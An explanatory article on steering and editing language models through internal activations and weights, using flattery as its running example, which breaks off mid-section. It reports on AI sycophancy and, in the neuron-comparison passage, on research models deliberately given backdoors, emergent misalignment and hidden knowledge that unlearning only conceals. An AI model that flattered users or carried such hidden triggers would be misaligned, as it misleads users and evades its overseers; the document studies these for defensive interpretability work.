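# Editing a language model's behaviour through its internal representations in post-training and in pre-training

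## Training stages, internal representations and the places where an edit can enter

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It produces an answer, an essay or a computer program by repeating that step. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers who want different behaviour usually train the model further, on new examples or new scores. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, can also look for patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to a concept, such as formality or refusal, and change the behaviour by acting on the pattern.

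If a user says that people should eat dessert at every meal, an assistant that has learned to flatter might reply that this is a great idea. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. The assistant's developers could try to remove it at several points, from the choice of the first training texts to the moment when the finished model writes a reply.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent example, a family of fully open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which some 23 billion are active for any one token. The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens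 of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text.

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on selected data. For the K2 flagship, this stage added 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and records of AI agents at work.

Post-training covers everything after that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as techniques that make a next-token model more useful, and sorts them into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response. If many of those responses open with praise, the model learns to do the same. In preference training, developers supply two responses to the same prompt and label the better one, and the model shifts towards the preferred kind. People often prefer to hear that they are right,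 so this method has long been suspected as the main cause of flattery. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts (complete responses or courses of action), a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

The order of the training stages varies. The K2 team trained five specialist copies of its flagship by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and then ran supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens. Smaller projects use far less data for post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so post-training accounts for less than one per cent of the data.

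The costs are lopsided in a similar way. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing time behind the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These are the final runs for its reasoning version, in hours of work by a single graphics processor (GPU):

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Mid-training | 29,058 | 2.4% |
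| Extension to longer texts | 23,497 | 1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference training | 661 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 7.9% |

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), everything up to the end of the long-text extension took about 47 calendar days, and post-training took about nine. A single post-training run takes little compute, but developers do many of them. Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs, failed runs and experiments, rather than final runs, consumed 82% of all GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 series, and more than 91% within each post-training method.

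The largest companies have also moved a long way from these proportions. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, pre-training falls from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The recent quarters are projections, but an argument that assumes post-training is a final step that takes little computing already looks dated for those companies.

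There is good evidence that sycophancy is in place before preference training, the stage usually blamed for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three open models saved at the end of each training stage. In all nine comparisons, the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning scored at least 92% as high as the copy saved after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

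It is harder to tell how much of it dates from pre-training. On a test of social advice, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 53% after pre-training to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. On a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the same model fell from 78% to 61%. The pre-training figures are less trustworthy than the fine-tuning figures, because a model fresh from pre-training does not converse reliably, and the researchers had to prompt it differently and discard incoherent replies.

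### What there is to edit

A model processes each token through a series of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The K2 flagship has 61 layers, and each activation contains 6,144 numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, rather than overwriting earlier layers' work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory that later layers can draw on. This is convenient for editing, because an engineer with access to the sum can add to it too.

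A list of 6,144 numbers is also a point in a space of 6,144 dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. Moving the point along that direction represents more of the concept. Researchers have reported such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. There is evidence both for and against the hypothesis that concepts in general correspond to directions.

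Researchers can find a concept with a probe, a small classifier that takes in an activation and returns a score, here for how flattering the text is. They train the probe on labelled activations without changing the model. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but as Sawant and Krejčí stress, it does not show that the model uses that information to produce its reply.

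Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. To separate them, the SAE, a second network, learns to rebuild each activation from a few active parts out of a large stock. Each part, called a feature, has its own direction, and a person or a language model labels it in words after looking at the texts that activate it. A feature can be narrower than the concept an engineer has in mind. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, suspect that even "bold text" may split into bold in one markup language and bold in another, and "flattery" could easily split the same way.

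### Deriving a steering vector

The simplest edit adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream. This approach dates back at least to Subramani and colleagues in 2022. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for an opposite prompt, such as "hate" from "love", and added the difference to the model's activations while it generated other text. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, which removes much of the noise.

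Their recipe needs pairs of texts that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible. They took multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion, and completed each question twice, once with the letter of the flattering answer and once with the letter of the other. They recorded the activation at that letter, at one chosen layer, and computed

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

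While the model writes, they add the vector to the activation h at every position after the user's prompt:

h' = h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes towards flattery and a negative one away from it.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and suppose three questions gave these (invented) values:

| The user asks about | Flattering answer | Candid answer | Difference |
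|---|---|---|---|
| a dessert diet | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| a poem | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| a business plan | (4, 3) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

So v = (2, 1). The subtraction removes whatever the two answers in a pair share, such as the topic. When a new user shows the model a song, the activation is (3, 2). With α = −1 the edit gives (3, 2) − (2, 1) = (1, 1), on the candid side. With α = +1 it gives (5, 3), among the flattering answers. With α = −3 it gives (−3, −1), which is far from every activation in the table, and we have no reason to expect sensible text from a model in a state it never reaches without the edit. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, and used small ones.

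The same vector can serve as a crude probe. The probe multiplies the first number by 2, adds the second, and labels the answer "flattery" if the total exceeds 8.5, halfway between the scores of the two means. It classifies five of the six answers correctly. The candid reply about the business plan scores 9, so it is wrongly labelled "flattery".

Real data are messy in this way too, which can make steering less reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviours and found that steering worked more dependably when the two groups separated cleanly along v and the individual differences pointed the same way. The three differences in the table agree quite well, with cosine similarities to v of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.89, where 1 means identical directions.

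Values of α from different papers cannot be compared directly. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), for example, describes a version that first rescales v to length 1. The vector (2, 1) has length 2.24, so a strength of −1 in the example would be −2.24 in that version.

The all-dessert diet example comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at layer 13. When they added the flattery vector at a strength of 2, the model praised the diet. When they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. This is one illustrative pair, and their multiple-choice results are less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the flattering answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability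 slightly, to 0.60, instead of raising it.

A more basic worry is that v may not represent what its name suggests. Flattering answers mostly agree with the user, so the subtraction may capture agreement along with flattery. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested this by presenting a model with opposite positions. Steering against sycophancy cut the model's agreement with both sides of evenly balanced opinions, by 92% and 75%, as it should. But it also cut agreement with correct statements of fact by 20%, so the vector carried a general push towards disagreement. The lost agreement with true statements is an off-target effect, a change that the edit was not meant to cause, and it can't be detected from the arithmetic that produces v.

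### Four places for an edit

With a direction for flattery in hand, or a probe or a feature, a developer can use it in four places.

1. The activations of a running model. This is steering as described above, with a negative α. The weights stay as they were, the operator can switch the edit off or choose a different strength for each request, and every reply depends on the extra addition taking place.

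2. The weights of a finished model. The developer changes some parameters directly, without an ordinary training run, for instance by writing the vector into them. The result is a variant model: a version that differs from the original by a known edit and that anyone can copy and run like any other model.

3. The forward pass or the gradient of a training run. The forward pass is the computation that turns input into output, and the gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would improve the model's score on an example. A developer can add the flattery vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In preventative steering the push goes, oddly, towards flattery: the vector already supplies the trait that the data call for, so the weights have less reason to learn it. Alternatively the developer can take the gradient apart and keep only some of it.

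4. The data or the reward. A probe can score every training example for flattery, and the developer drops the worst. A related trick, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to flatter to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model ties the habit to the instruction. In reinforcement learning the score from the probe can enter the reward itself. Bhalla and colleagues write this as r' = r − λs, where r is the original reward, s the score for the unwanted concept and λ the weight of the penalty. If a flattering reply earns 7 with s = 3, and a candid one earns 6 with s = 1, then λ = 1 turns 7 against 6 into 4 against 5, and training now favours candour. Changing the reward in this way amounts to reweighting the responses that the model could already give.

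The first two places require an existing model. The other two also apply to pre-training, at least in principle, because pre-training also uses data and gradients.

### Naming the concept

These edits are expert-guided, meaning that a person, or an AI agent acting for one, names the concept to change. Ordinary training supplies only examples or scores. When a rater prefers a candid reply to a flattering one, the label records only which reply the rater preferred. The two replies probably also differ in length, tone and layout, and the label does not show which difference mattered.

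*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the alternative with a model that trains on arithmetic in pirate slang. Without intervention, the model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire compares the gradient from such a text with the direction of each SAE feature, which gives a list of labelled features and how strongly training on the text would push on each. The list includes arithmetic, pirate speech and unexpected features such as transitional phrases that begin with "So". If a person objects to the pirate talk, a suitable algorithm can leave the corresponding features out of the update. Goodfire also imagines using a language model in place of the expert, which would apply a written constitution to choose what the model being trained should learn from each text.

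The expert doesn't have to guess what to name. Bhalla and colleagues ran an SAE over a widely used preference dataset and looked for features that were more active in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. Among other things, they found a cluster of physics questions where the preferred replies went along with a user's speculation instead of correcting it. Nobody had intended to teach that, and a developer who sees it can decide whether the model should learn it.

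All of this depends on how well a direction's name matches what the direction changes in the model. An engineer who used the vector from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* to reduce flattery would have made the model agree less overall, even with true statements.

An untrained network has no direction for flattery, so a developer can't use a probe or a steering vector on it until pre-training is partly done. Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that the habit is already well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The best time to edit might be between those two points or after both, or it might be better to choose different text before training starts. To compare these options, a developer needs to know how much each reduces the flattery, what else it changes, whether the change survives later training, and how much it costs.

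## Arguments and observations on why post-training suits targeted edits

Tom McGrath, who wrote the Goodfire essay in February 2026, expects targeted edits to pay off first in post-training. He compares the pre-trained model to a block of marble, which the developer then carves. The comparison packs several claims together, and some have much better evidence than others. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

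1. By the end of pre-training, most of a model's representations and internal structure have formed.
2. Post-training mostly selects among them. It makes some more active and others less, and builds little that is new.
3. Interpretability tools can split the model into parts and label them, so a developer can tell what a training example would change before it changes anything.
4. Algorithms exist that keep some of those changes and discard the rest.

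If all this is right, a developer can promote or suppress a named concept during post-training. McGrath adds that the tools have much more to work with at this stage than earlier in training.

He values labels because they let a developer use feedback in words, which conveys far more than a preference between two replies. In his pirate example, software could match the complaint "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" to the labelled features and act on it.

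This is mainly an argument against editing early in training, because a model in mid-training has nearly as much structure to label as one in post-training, and a finished model has all of it. It gives no reason to prefer fine-tuning to steering a finished model. McGrath claims only "the vast majority of the initial benefit" for post-training, so editing in pre-training could still bring benefits later.

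### The selection claim as a formula

Bhalla and colleagues, McGrath among them, put the idea of selection into mathematics in June 2026. They treat the model as a policy, π, which assigns a probability to every response y to a prompt x. Call the policy before this round of training π0. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π‖π0).

Here r is the reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π0) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

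π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the KL divergence and collect terms. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). Training can't affect the first part, and the second part is never above zero and reaches it only when π equals π*.

So the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, which means that a response with probability zero stays at zero.

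This is selection in a strict sense, but only of responses. The formula does not describe what happens inside the network, which could develop entirely new mechanisms to produce the reweighted responses. It also describes an optimum that real training only approaches, and it does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which normally has neither a reward nor this penalty.

If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, its exponential is a product in which each concept has its own factor, so a developer can remove a concept by dividing out its factor. In an invented example with β = 1, a model can give four kinds of answer to a question, each either correct or incorrect and either flattering or not. Its answers are correct half the time and, independently, flattering 40% of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), which triples their weight, and flattering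 answers earn 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which doubles theirs.

| Answer | Before training | Factor | After training | Factor without flattery term | After training without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, candid | 0.30 | 3 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Correct, flattering | 0.20 | 6 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, candid | 0.30 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, flattering | 0.20 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.10 |

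Under the full reward, correct answers rise from 50% to 75% and flattery rises from 40% to 57%. Without the flattery term, correct answers still reach 75%, but flattery stays at 40%.

Taking the term out stops this round of training from adding flattery, but does not remove any that the model already had. Yang and colleagues found that most of the habit is in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who wants less of it needs to penalise it. In this example, halving the weight of flattering answers would reduce flattery to 25% and leave correct answers at 75%.

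### When the concepts are tangled

The example works neatly because it assumes that correctness and flattery are independent, as Bhalla and colleagues state. This assumption can fail in two ways.

The model's existing behaviour may link the concepts. If the totals stay the same but the model praises users mostly when it has a good answer, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 in the order of the table, a reward for correctness alone raises flattery from 40% to 50%, even though flattery isn't rewarded. The full reward would have produced 80% correct answers, so removing the flattery term lowers accuracy by five points, to 75%.

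The raters' response to flattery may instead depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose flattery sways them only when the answer is wrong, so that the factors are 3, 3, 1 and 2. Then there is no single flattery term to remove. A developer who assumes there is one, and halves the factor of every flattering answer, penalises flattery in correct answers too. With the original probabilities, this gives an accuracy of 71%, whereas a reward for correctness alone would have given 75%.

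Real concepts are not always independent. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training mixed up the morality of a text with its grammar. Similarly, the sycophancy vector also reduced agreement with true statements. A developer can check for both problems before training by scoring a few thousand of the model's replies for each concept, and by comparing the reward for flattery on correct answers with the reward for flattery on wrong ones. Rough independence may be enough. Most of the interventions that Bhalla and colleagues tried on deliberately planted traits reduced those traits substantially.

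### Does fine-tuning reuse what pre-training built?

Researchers can't tell from the formula what happens inside the network, so they compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, for example neuron by neuron. A neuron here is a unit in a layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately. It computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream, so it works like a built-in steering vector whose strength depends on the context.

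*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. The models were open-weight and had been deliberately trained to have quirks. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Some showed emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful more widely. Others had picked up a preference through subliminal learning, from data that seem unrelated to it.

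They conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pre-training. Looking at neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models. This is fairly direct evidence for selection, but these behaviours are all narrow quirks. A model could learn a quirk by reusing existing neuron functions and still develop new ones over a long reinforcement learning run.

The conclusion also depends on neurons having functions that a person can name, which many researchers have doubted because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases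 they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, reached a similar view of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the Goodfire paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

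In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same allowance of 2.9%, and pointed out that one model is weak evidence for a general claim. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Inspecting an update before applying it therefore takes more reading as models grow, although a language model can do much of the reading.

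Other comparisons also suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing parts of the model. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared neuron activation patterns in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 before and after fine-tuning on particular domains, and found that the patterns barely changed in any layer. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* found in synthetic settings that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Neither result rules out a few important new parts, because a small change in the pattern can still change behaviour a lot.

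Researchers have also looked for new parts directly, with SAEs and with crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for two models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on crosscoder features that seemed to exist in only one of the two models. These features were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated things. Researchers changed the crosscoder's training objective and ran tests on synthetic data, and found that such a difference can come partly from how the crosscoder is trained.

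*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one remedy, fine-tuning an SAE in steps that change the model and the data separately. *Diff Mining* (2026) does not use feature dictionaries. It subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, across many texts, and ranks the tokens whose scores rose most. The ranking shows what the fine-tuned model now tends to write, but not which parts of the model produce it.

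### The trace of a narrow fine-tune

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked whether they could work out what a model had learned from fine-tuning without seeing the training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens.

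Then they interpreted the difference with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They translated the difference into the tokens it most resembles, and they also scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector. One model had been trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. The tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

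They tested 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to name the purpose of the fine-tuning. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the right general topic.

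| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues also tested what the difference does by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along it with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them. So a narrow fine-tune adds something much like a steering vector that is always on, which helps the model predict the training data but also affects its predictions of other text.

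The translation step can return only tokens from the model's existing vocabulary, so it would have produced a list of familiar words even for a new feature. The result therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning only acts on directions that were already there.

The traces also seem specific to narrow training. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace, and fine-tuning on a whole domain left weaker traces. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces sharply, and when there was as much web text as fine-tuning text, no agent averaged above grade 2. In one model, the added text also made it harder to teach the intended facts. Much of what researchers know about reuse comes from models with narrow quirks, so it may not apply to a commercial assistant.

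### An assistant from a frozen base model

If pre-training has already built everything an assistant needs, a very small change should be enough to bring it out. A contributor to the forum LessWrong tested this in *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*. The contributor froze Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model with about 4 billion parameters, and trained only steering vectors. The smaller version used one vector for each of the 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in all. The larger used three per layer, about 276,000 numbers, which is less than 0.01% of the model's parameter count.

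Training the vectors by gradient descent on 100 to 20,000 example conversations took from 15 minutes to about three hours on a consumer graphics card. With the vectors applied, the base model followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. On 25 tasks graded by another language model, the best versions scored close to Qwen's instruction-tuned model. Their main weakness was failing to end their turn. One of the better versions lasted six to eight exchanges before it also started writing the user's part.

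The test is small, two of the eleven runs produced gibberish, and the experimenter advises treating the scores with caution. I would also not take the title literally, because training vectors on conversations is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Still, the experiment shows that a very small learned change can turn this base model into a passable assistant.

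That fits selection well, but it doesn't show that ordinary post-training works the same way. The effective vectors were far smaller than the activation magnitudes the post reports for the base and instruction-tuned models, and the experimenter took this as a sign that the two methods work by very different mechanisms. Developers also add conversations and instructions late in text-prediction training, as the K2 team did in mid-training, so assistant behaviour already present in a base model may come from that data.

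A result on backtracking, where a reasoning model stops partway and tries another approach, complicates this account. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Backtracking increased when they added this direction to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from that base, but not when they added it to the base model itself.

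So fine-tuning repurposed a direction that already existed after pre-training, attaching a new behaviour to it. "Selects among existing representations" is a fair description of this, but a developer who had labelled the direction in the base model would have had no reason to call it backtracking.

### Behaviours that are too rare to select

If post-training multiplies old probabilities, it should struggle with a behaviour that the model almost never shows. By the formula, raising a behaviour from 10% to 50% means multiplying its odds by 9, which takes a reward advantage of 2.2β. Raising it from one in a million to 50% means multiplying its odds by about a million, which takes an advantage of 13.8β. Reinforcement learning also has to sample the behaviour before it can reward it, and at one in a million that would take about a million rollouts on average.

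Bhalla and colleagues agree that post-training of this kind almost certainly can't teach such a behaviour without damaging other abilities. They avoided the problem by adding examples of the behaviour to the supervised fine-tuning data before applying preference training. Supervised fine-tuning is also post-training, so the objection is to the claim that post-training only selects existing behaviours.

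Fine-tuning can do more than select among features a network already has. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that when a small network has learned some features and faces a task that needs one more, fine-tuning learns the missing feature and preserves the useful old ones. The proof covers one new neuron in a two-layer network, so it shows that this is possible but not how often it happens in a language model.

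I suspect it happens more as post-training grows. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest companies now use more compute for post-training than for pre-training, and none of the comparisons described here includes a model after a post-training run of that size.

### Why a concept comes back

McGrath warns that the most obvious way to stop a model from learning a concept, deleting it from the gradient, eventually fails. This method replaces the gradient g with g − (g·v)v, where v is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, so that the update has no component along v. But expressing the concept still helps the model fit the data, so the model learns another way to express it.

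A toy model with two numbers shows how training can produce a behaviour even when the developer blocks the feature labelled for it. The amount of pirate talk is p = a + 0.2b, where a is the labelled pirate feature and b is an unlabelled feature that also makes pirate words slightly more likely. Both start at zero, and the training texts call for p = 1, with a loss of (1 − p)². Ordinary training mostly raises a. If the developer blocks a, holding it at zero, the gradient on b is small but not zero, so b slowly rises to 5, which also brings p to 1.

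The model takes 26 times as long to learn to talk like a pirate, so the method appears to work for a while. By the end of training, the model talks like a pirate as much as it would have without the edit. The labelled feature stays at zero throughout, so a developer who checked only that feature would think the edit had succeeded.

The same toy example suggests a better method. If the developer adds 1 to a during training, p is already 1, so the loss is zero and b does not change. When the developer removes the 1 after training, p drops to 0. This is a simple version of preventative steering, and Bhalla and colleagues call the general idea "explaining away" a concept. Real steering vectors work less cleanly, because they supply only part of a trait and usually add something else.

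McGrath's essay includes no experiment showing that projection fails, but the reasoning is hard to fault wherever a concept can affect the output through more than one route. In a related result, Minder and colleagues deleted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, and this did little to remove the traces they had found. McGrath also says that Goodfire has ways of modifying the gradient that training has not yet bypassed. It is disputed whether developers should train on interpretability signals at all.

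### Abilities, labels and hidden knowledge

Flattery and pirate talk affect a whole reply, and a single direction could plausibly capture most of either one. Proving a theorem takes many different, interdependent steps, so there may be no compact direction for it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

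McGrath grants much of this. He says that current tools rely on straight directions while models also represent things along curved surfaces, that researchers are only beginning to understand circuits, and that Goodfire's techniques shape relatively simple behaviours. He replies that broad traits such as verbosity or caution are already fairly easy to detect and shape. I think he is right, so the argument applies much better to a model's manner and dispositions than to its abilities.

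Labels can also become inaccurate as training changes the parts they describe. Representations seem to change less in post-training than in pre-training, which favours post-training but doesn't remove the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that whether they transfer depends on the model and on the fine-tuning. The effect of the backtracking direction also changed with fine-tuning. A developer would need to retest labels during a long run by steering with the labelled features, since rereading the texts that activate a feature would not reveal a change in what it does.

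Finally, a model may still contain knowledge or tendencies that no longer show in its output. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget something, in this case hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Hiding may be good enough for flattery, since the developer only cares how the model behaves, but it is not enough for knowledge that an attacker might try to recover. In that case, leaving the material out of pre-training looks more attractive.

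## Experiments that edit a finished model and produce variants

If a developer writes a direction for flattery into a model's weights, the resulting variant behaves as if someone were always steering it along that direction.

### From a vector to a set of weights

Each layer ends by multiplying a list of inputs x by a matrix W and, in many models, adding a fixed list of numbers b, the bias. The sum joins the residual stream. If an engineer steers at that point, the stream receives

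Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv),

so replacing b with b + αv has exactly the same effect. With the flattery vector from the earlier example, v = (2, 1), a strength of −1 turns a bias of (0, 0) into (−2, −1). An output of (3, 2) becomes (1, 1), just as it did with steering.

The bias acts on every token, including those in the user's prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the prompt. The operator also can't switch the bias off for a single request.

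A bias pushes equally hard on every text. To make the push depend on the text, the engineer can change W instead:

W' = W + αvsᵀ.

The matrix vsᵀ contains every product of a number in v with a number in s. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because all its columns point along one direction. Multiplying by x gives

W'x = Wx + α(s·x)v.

The push is still along v, but its size now depends on s·x, so s works like a probe that reads the input. Suppose W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), s is (1, 0) and α is −1. Then both rows of W' are (−1, 1), and the two kinds of edit compare like this:

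| Input x | s·x | Original output | With the bias edit | With the rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |

If the first input number is high when users share their own work, the rank-one edit makes the model more candid about their songs and does not change its answers about geography.

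Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, trained quadratic probes, which use squares and products of the activation's numbers, and steered each activation in the direction that changes the probe's score fastest. This steering adds a matrix times the activation plus a constant, so it can be folded exactly into the neighbouring weights and biases. They proved that no smooth probe of a more complicated form allows exact folding. In their tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, steering with quadratic probes worked as well as adding a constant vector, or better.

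Some models, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, have no biases to edit. This open model has 873 million parameters and tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradients to choose which weights to change to stop the repetition. Most of the chosen weights multiply one of four inputs that hardly vary from token to token. One of these inputs stays close to −2.7, so lowering a weight in its column by 0.037 adds about 0.1 to the residual stream whatever the text is, much as a bias would.

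Syed checked this by training an edit confined to the four columns and calculating three vectors, one for each affected layer, that should have the same effect. On 96 mathematics problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7%, and the unedited model with the three vectors added 45.8%. The edited model finished its reasoning on 69 problems, compared with 57 for the model with the vectors, so the vectors reproduce most but not all of the edit's effect.

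### One set of weights, many variants

Every choice of concept, layer and strength gives a different model. Ten concepts in 24 layers at five strengths would make 1,200 variants of Qwen3.5-0.8B. A developer could store them all as one copy of the weights and 240 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The vectors would add less than 0.03% to the size of the model.

Most of those variants would be useless, and it is hard to predict which. When Syed put the sum of his three vectors into the first layer alone, the model scored 21% on the full set of 500 problems, compared with 45% when each vector's edit was in its own layer and 15% with no edit. An edit's strength is also hard to predict. When he split another edit into two parts, the model finished only 60 to 70 of the 500 answers with either part alone, but about 340 with both.

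In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) produced a more extreme case, a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He trained the vectors to do this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens with vectors made from contrasting texts. But it does mean that a developer's test results for a variant at α = 1 may not hold for the variant at α = 2.

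### When steering can match fine-tuning

*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a 2025 analysis by Adila and Cooper from the Sprocket Lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compares the two methods inside a single layer to examine whether steering can, in turn, imitate fine-tuning.

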